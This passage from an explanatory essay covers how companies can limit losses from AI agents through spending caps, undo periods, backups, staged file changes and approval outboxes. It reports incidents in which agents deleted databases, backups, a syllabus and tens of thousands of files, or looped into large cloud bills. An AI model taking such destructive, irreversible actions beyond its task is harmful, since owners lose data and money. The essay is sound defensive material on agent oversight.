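2. Good monitoring finds the trace and alerts someone.
3. That person can stop the agent before the damage becomes serious.

Broad permissions can do serious harm even when detection is fast. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) reports that the PocketOS agent deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. A manager who opened a perfect alert five minutes later would have been far too late. An automatic stop would hardly have been better, because the agent deleted everything with a single call, which could not be interrupted once the provider had accepted it.

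Both kinds of damage occur in practice. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, counts 137 incidents in which AI systems did real damage. About half were deletions (69 in the chart, 65 in the text), and the chart lists another 29 as hidden corruption.

### How long an error can last

A single condition covers both kinds of protection:

loss per day × detection delay ≤ tolerable loss

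If the company can tolerate losing £5,000 to any one error, an error that costs £120 a day can last 41.7 days (£5,000 ÷ £120). Somebody has to find it within 41 days, or within 36 if correcting the agent takes another five.

The limit applies to the longest delay the company is willing to risk, so the average delay is a poor guide. If inspections find every error, one every 36 days is enough. If each inspection has only a 30% chance of finding the error, the company needs nine within the 36 days for a 95% chance of finding it. Inspecting every four days at £300 a time would cost about £27,000 a year, so a more reliable inspection would probably be cheaper.

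If the company can't find the error sooner, it has to check more of the agent's work. With a delay of 90 days, the loss has to stay below about £55 a day. All the overpayments are among the 40 daily invoices that carry a discount, so a clerk could check 22 of these before payment and leave 18 to the agent, which would lower the expected loss to £54 a day. A clerk who can recognise the error would also have about an 80% chance of seeing it on the first day, so checking more of the work usually shortens the delay.

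A growing loss leaves less time. If the daily loss starts at zero and rises by £12 a day, the total passes £5,000 on day 29. Other errors do most of their damage at once, which adds a term to the condition:

immediate loss + loss per day × detection delay ≤ tolerable loss

Deleting the ledger costs £900,000 immediately, so faster detection alone cannot bring the loss under the limit. That requires a narrower permission or a way to undo the deletion.

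### Removing a right or finding errors sooner

Using the earlier loss table, the company can compare one improvement of each kind:

| Change | Expected loss per year | Cost of one occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's right to delete ledger records | Falls from £9,000 to £0 | £900,000, no longer possible |
| Find misread discounts after 10 days instead of 30 | Falls from £14,400 to £4,800 | Falls from £3,600 to £1,200 |

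After costs, removing the right saves the company more than finding the discounts sooner. Removing it cuts expected losses by £9,000 a year and costs almost nothing, because the agent never uses it. Finding the discounts sooner cuts expected losses by £9,600 a year, but an average delay of 10 days requires an inspection every 20 days. Those inspections cost about £5,500 a year even if they miss nothing, which leaves a net saving of about £4,100.

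The £9,000 estimate is based on a guessed rate, but even the lowest plausible saving, £900 a year, justifies an hour's work. A misread discount that lasts 30 days is already within the £5,000 limit, whereas a deleted ledger costs 180 times that amount.

The company also has to remove the agent's right to change existing entries, because an agent that can overwrite amounts can ruin the ledger without deleting anything. If the agent's credential only allows it to add entries, it can't overwrite or delete them, but it can still correct a mistake by adding an entry that cancels the wrong one.

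Making both changes lowers the expected loss from £29,400 to £10,800 a year. More than half of the remaining loss comes from overwritten bank details, which neither change affects.

### An agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour

Some losses grow so fast that they need to be detected within minutes. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from a Mandiant report. An accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions, with no attacker involved.

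*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the same report in more detail. The agent had to resolve anomalies in a financial company's ledger and could read and write the billing databases directly. It found a corrupted empty value, the tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record.

At over $800 a minute, the agent would have reached a tolerable loss of $5,000 in about six minutes. Spending alerts are much slower. Amazon's cloud logs a call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later (InfoQ, 2026). A full day at the accounting agent's rate would have cost $1.2 million. That figure is realistic for uncapped access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes thieves who used a stolen key to make over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, leaving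 the owner with nearly $1 million in charges.

A budget doesn't necessarily prevent overspending. Morales, writing for Tom's Hardware, describes a Google Cloud customer who had a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap but was billed $18,000 after an attacker used a forgotten public key.

Churchill therefore argues for a limit that software checks before each call. If the next call would exceed the limit, the software blocks the call, and the agent stops and alerts a person. The accounting agent's calls cost about $3.30 each, so a cap of 200 calls would have limited the bill to around $670. He also wants an agent to stop when it meets an error it can't resolve, which would have ended this run almost immediately.

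SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes a simulation in which the security company Forcepoint tested such limits. A research agent read a source that kept suggesting further topics to investigate. Without limits on its calls or on how far it followed the topics, it made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10. With those limits and an automatic stop, it made one call for $0.02. The size of the gap means little, because Forcepoint had capped the demonstration at 500 calls. An agent that stops after one call may also have done very little research.

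The cap has to cover the whole task as well as each request, because the total can keep growing while each request stays within its own limit. SC Media cites an estimate by OWASP, a software security organisation, that the cost of one turn can climb from about $0.001 to $0.50 by turn 100 as the agent rereads a growing history.

The invoice agent normally makes five calls per invoice, so a cap of ten per invoice would catch a loop quickly and rarely interrupt ordinary work. The cap would not catch the discount errors, because overpaying takes as many calls as paying correctly.

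### Undo periods

The undo period is the time during which the company can still reverse an action at acceptable cost. *POLAR* gives the definition from classical planning research, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the original state, as *POLAR* (2026) puts it in its review of earlier work. That definition has no deadline, but most real actions do:

| Action | How to undo it | What ends the undo period |
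|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | Restore the earlier version | The system deletes the earlier version |
| Writing to a database | Write the old value back | Other people or programs act on the wrong value |
| Making a payment | Remove it from the queue | The bank sends the money, and the recipient then has to agree to return it |
| Sending an email | Delete it from the outbox | The email leaves the outbox, and the recipient may read it |

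*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, notes that payments and messages often cannot literally be undone because they change things the agent does not own.

To reverse an error, the company needs

undo period > detection delay + time to carry out the undo

The same tool call can have different undo periods. If the agent overpays a regular supplier by £60, the supplier can deduct the excess from an invoice months later. If the agent sends the money to a stranger, the undo period may end when the bank processes the payment that night.

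The company can often lengthen the undo period cheaply by delaying payments. If suppliers allow 30 days for payment, the agent can schedule each payment for day 28 instead of the same night. If inspections every 21 days find every error, the clerk would then catch all the overpayments while they were still in the queue. The wait costs nothing unless a supplier offers a discount for paying early.

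William Baude, a law professor, was lucky that he could still undo an AI agent's mistake when he discovered it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he asked Claude to update page numbers and went to lunch. When he came back, he found a note from Claude reporting that it had deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Dropbox, an online storage service, still had the files, and he later recovered them.

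### Backups that are too new, too old or missing

Keeping backups for 30 days does not fix an error that began 60 days ago. Suppose the company copies its ledger every night, deletes each copy after 30 days, and discovers the discount error on day 60. The oldest copy dates from day 30 and contains 60 wrong entries. Restoring it would remove only the 60 wrong entries made since then, and would also remove 11,940 correct ones.

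Restoring the ledger could also cause duplicate payments. The bank has paid the 12,000 invoices from the past 30 days, but the restored ledger would list them as unpaid, so the agent might pay them again. *Always-On Agents* describes duplicated actions after a restart as a typical failure.

Restoring a copy from before the error began would remove all 120 wrong entries but also discard 23,880 correct ones. It is usually better to keep the current ledger and correct the 120 entries individually, using the old copy to look up what they should contain. Restoring the whole ledger makes sense after a deletion that somebody notices the same day, because the latest copy is still nearly complete.

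The company therefore needs recent copies to undo deletions and old ones to undo hidden errors. It could keep daily copies for 30 days and monthly copies for 14 months, for a total of only 44 copies.

A backup can also turn out not to exist. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent with access to a production company's server had deleted the finished season of the television show The Challenge Sverige. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that TV4's programme director did not completely rule out AI involvement. The agent's role remains disputed, but TV4 confirmed the deletion and the failed backup.

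The raw footage survived, so the staff can re-edit the season. The premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027, and TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost. Better monitoring of the server would have saved little of that work, because without a backup the undo period was zero.

Because backups can fail without anyone noticing, the company should test them every month by deleting an unimportant file and restoring it. The original invoices and bank statements would serve the same purpose as the raw footage, since staff could rebuild the ledger from them, though at considerable expense.

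Backups need to be kept where the agent cannot reach them. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a coding agent clearing out a test folder full of junctions, which are Windows folders that point to files stored elsewhere. The agent followed them and deleted about 48,000 of the developer's working files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the stored history in Git, the program that keeps earlier versions of code, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. Judging by the Reddit discussion where the story first appeared, the developer had no copy on another machine.

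### Holding changes back until somebody checks them

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the reports gave the information, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately and 10% later, yet 40% of cases were unrecoverable. People are more likely to publish their worst experiences, so the share of unrecoverable cases is probably lower for agents in general. Even so, for files, short undo periods seem to be a bigger problem than slow detection.

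Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a separate area, in three steps:

1. The agent changes or deletes a file. It sees the new version, but the original stays as it was.
2. After each command, the agent receives a list of what changed and can return to the state before the command.
3. At the end, the user reviews all the changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

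They tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it took the damage for normal behaviour, for example when a script deleted the source code after copying it. The user could still recover the original files if they noticed the problem in the review, but the experiment did not test whether users would. The projects contained at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easier to spot than in a real project.

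With YoloFS, the agent succeeded 99% of the time on 112 simple file tasks, compared with 98% without it, and needed the user's permission less than half as often.

Emails and payments need a different method because they affect the outside world, and an agent can't work on a private copy of that. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole task as one transaction, a group of actions that either all take effect or all fail. The system makes local changes in a separate copy, holds outgoing actions in an outbox, and checks everything together before releasing anything. In the paper's example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is allowed, but together they could leak the key.

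Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky tasks of this kind. Ordinary execution let the harmful action through every time, methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers left the wait for human approval out of Cordon's speed measurements, which matters for a company that wants its invoices paid overnight. They also adapted the competing defences themselves, so an outside comparison might find a smaller gap.

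An outbox would help the invoice company catch wrong bank details before it pays. If the agent changes a supplier's account number and queues a payment to the new account in the same batch, the software can hold both until a clerk confirms the change. The £60 overpayments would still go out unless the software also checked payments against the contracts.

### Undoing one action with another

Once an action has left the outbox, the company can only compensate for it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains the saga, a method database researchers developed that splits a long job into smaller transactions and gives each one a second action that undoes it. If the last step of processing an invoice fails, the software works backwards, cancelling the payment, restoring the supplier record and adding a ledger entry that reverses the original.

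Compensation can fail too. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) stresses that it is a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies. The paper also warns that an action may have taken effect even if the other system returned an error. If the connection drops while the agent is queuing a payment, the bank may already have the request, and trying again could pay the supplier twice. To prevent this, the bank has to recognise a repeated request by its number and ignore it. A log on the company's side is not enough, and *Agent libOS* (2026) makes the same point about outside actions in general.

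Some systems rely on a language model to undo an agent's actions. SagaLLM, for example, has a model work out the compensating actions when it plans a task. *Robust Agent Compensation* argues that the model can invent the details these actions need, such as which payment to cancel. An ordinary program that reads those details from the log would be safer.

That program should have its own credential. If the agent could cancel payments and overwrite supplier records to repair its errors, it could also do both by mistake.

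### Widening permissions gradually

A company rarely knows on the first day which permissions an agent will need. Zhong and colleagues found that strict fixed rules can lead people to turn off protection. One user disabled delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

When the agent tries to open a file outside its project, the YoloFS filesystem therefore pauses the request and asks the user, who can allow it once or set a rule for that file or folder. The user can tighten the rule at any time.

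For the invoice agent, the company could widen the amount of unchecked work as evidence builds up. The joint limit gives the amount:

unchecked invoices per day ≤ tolerable loss ÷ (detection delay × cost per error × highest plausible error rate)

If n randomly chosen invoices contain no errors, the highest plausible error rate is 3/n, by the rule of three. With a loss limit of £5,000, a 30-day detection delay and a cost of £60 per error, the agent could handle 92 unchecked invoices a day after 100 clean ones, and all 400 daily invoices after 432 clean ones. The true error rate is 1 in 200, so a clerk who recognises every error would have an 89% chance of finding one before the agent reached 400 invoices a day. A clerk who recognises only 30% of errors would need to check 1,440 invoices without finding one before the company could justify the full workload.

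A new model, new instructions or a new kind of discount should restart the count, because the old invoices are weak evidence of how the agent will handle the change. A clean record also doesn't justify letting the agent change bank details on its own. If the agent made one such error every ten years on average, most years would pass without one, so a year without an error doesn't show that the agent is safe.
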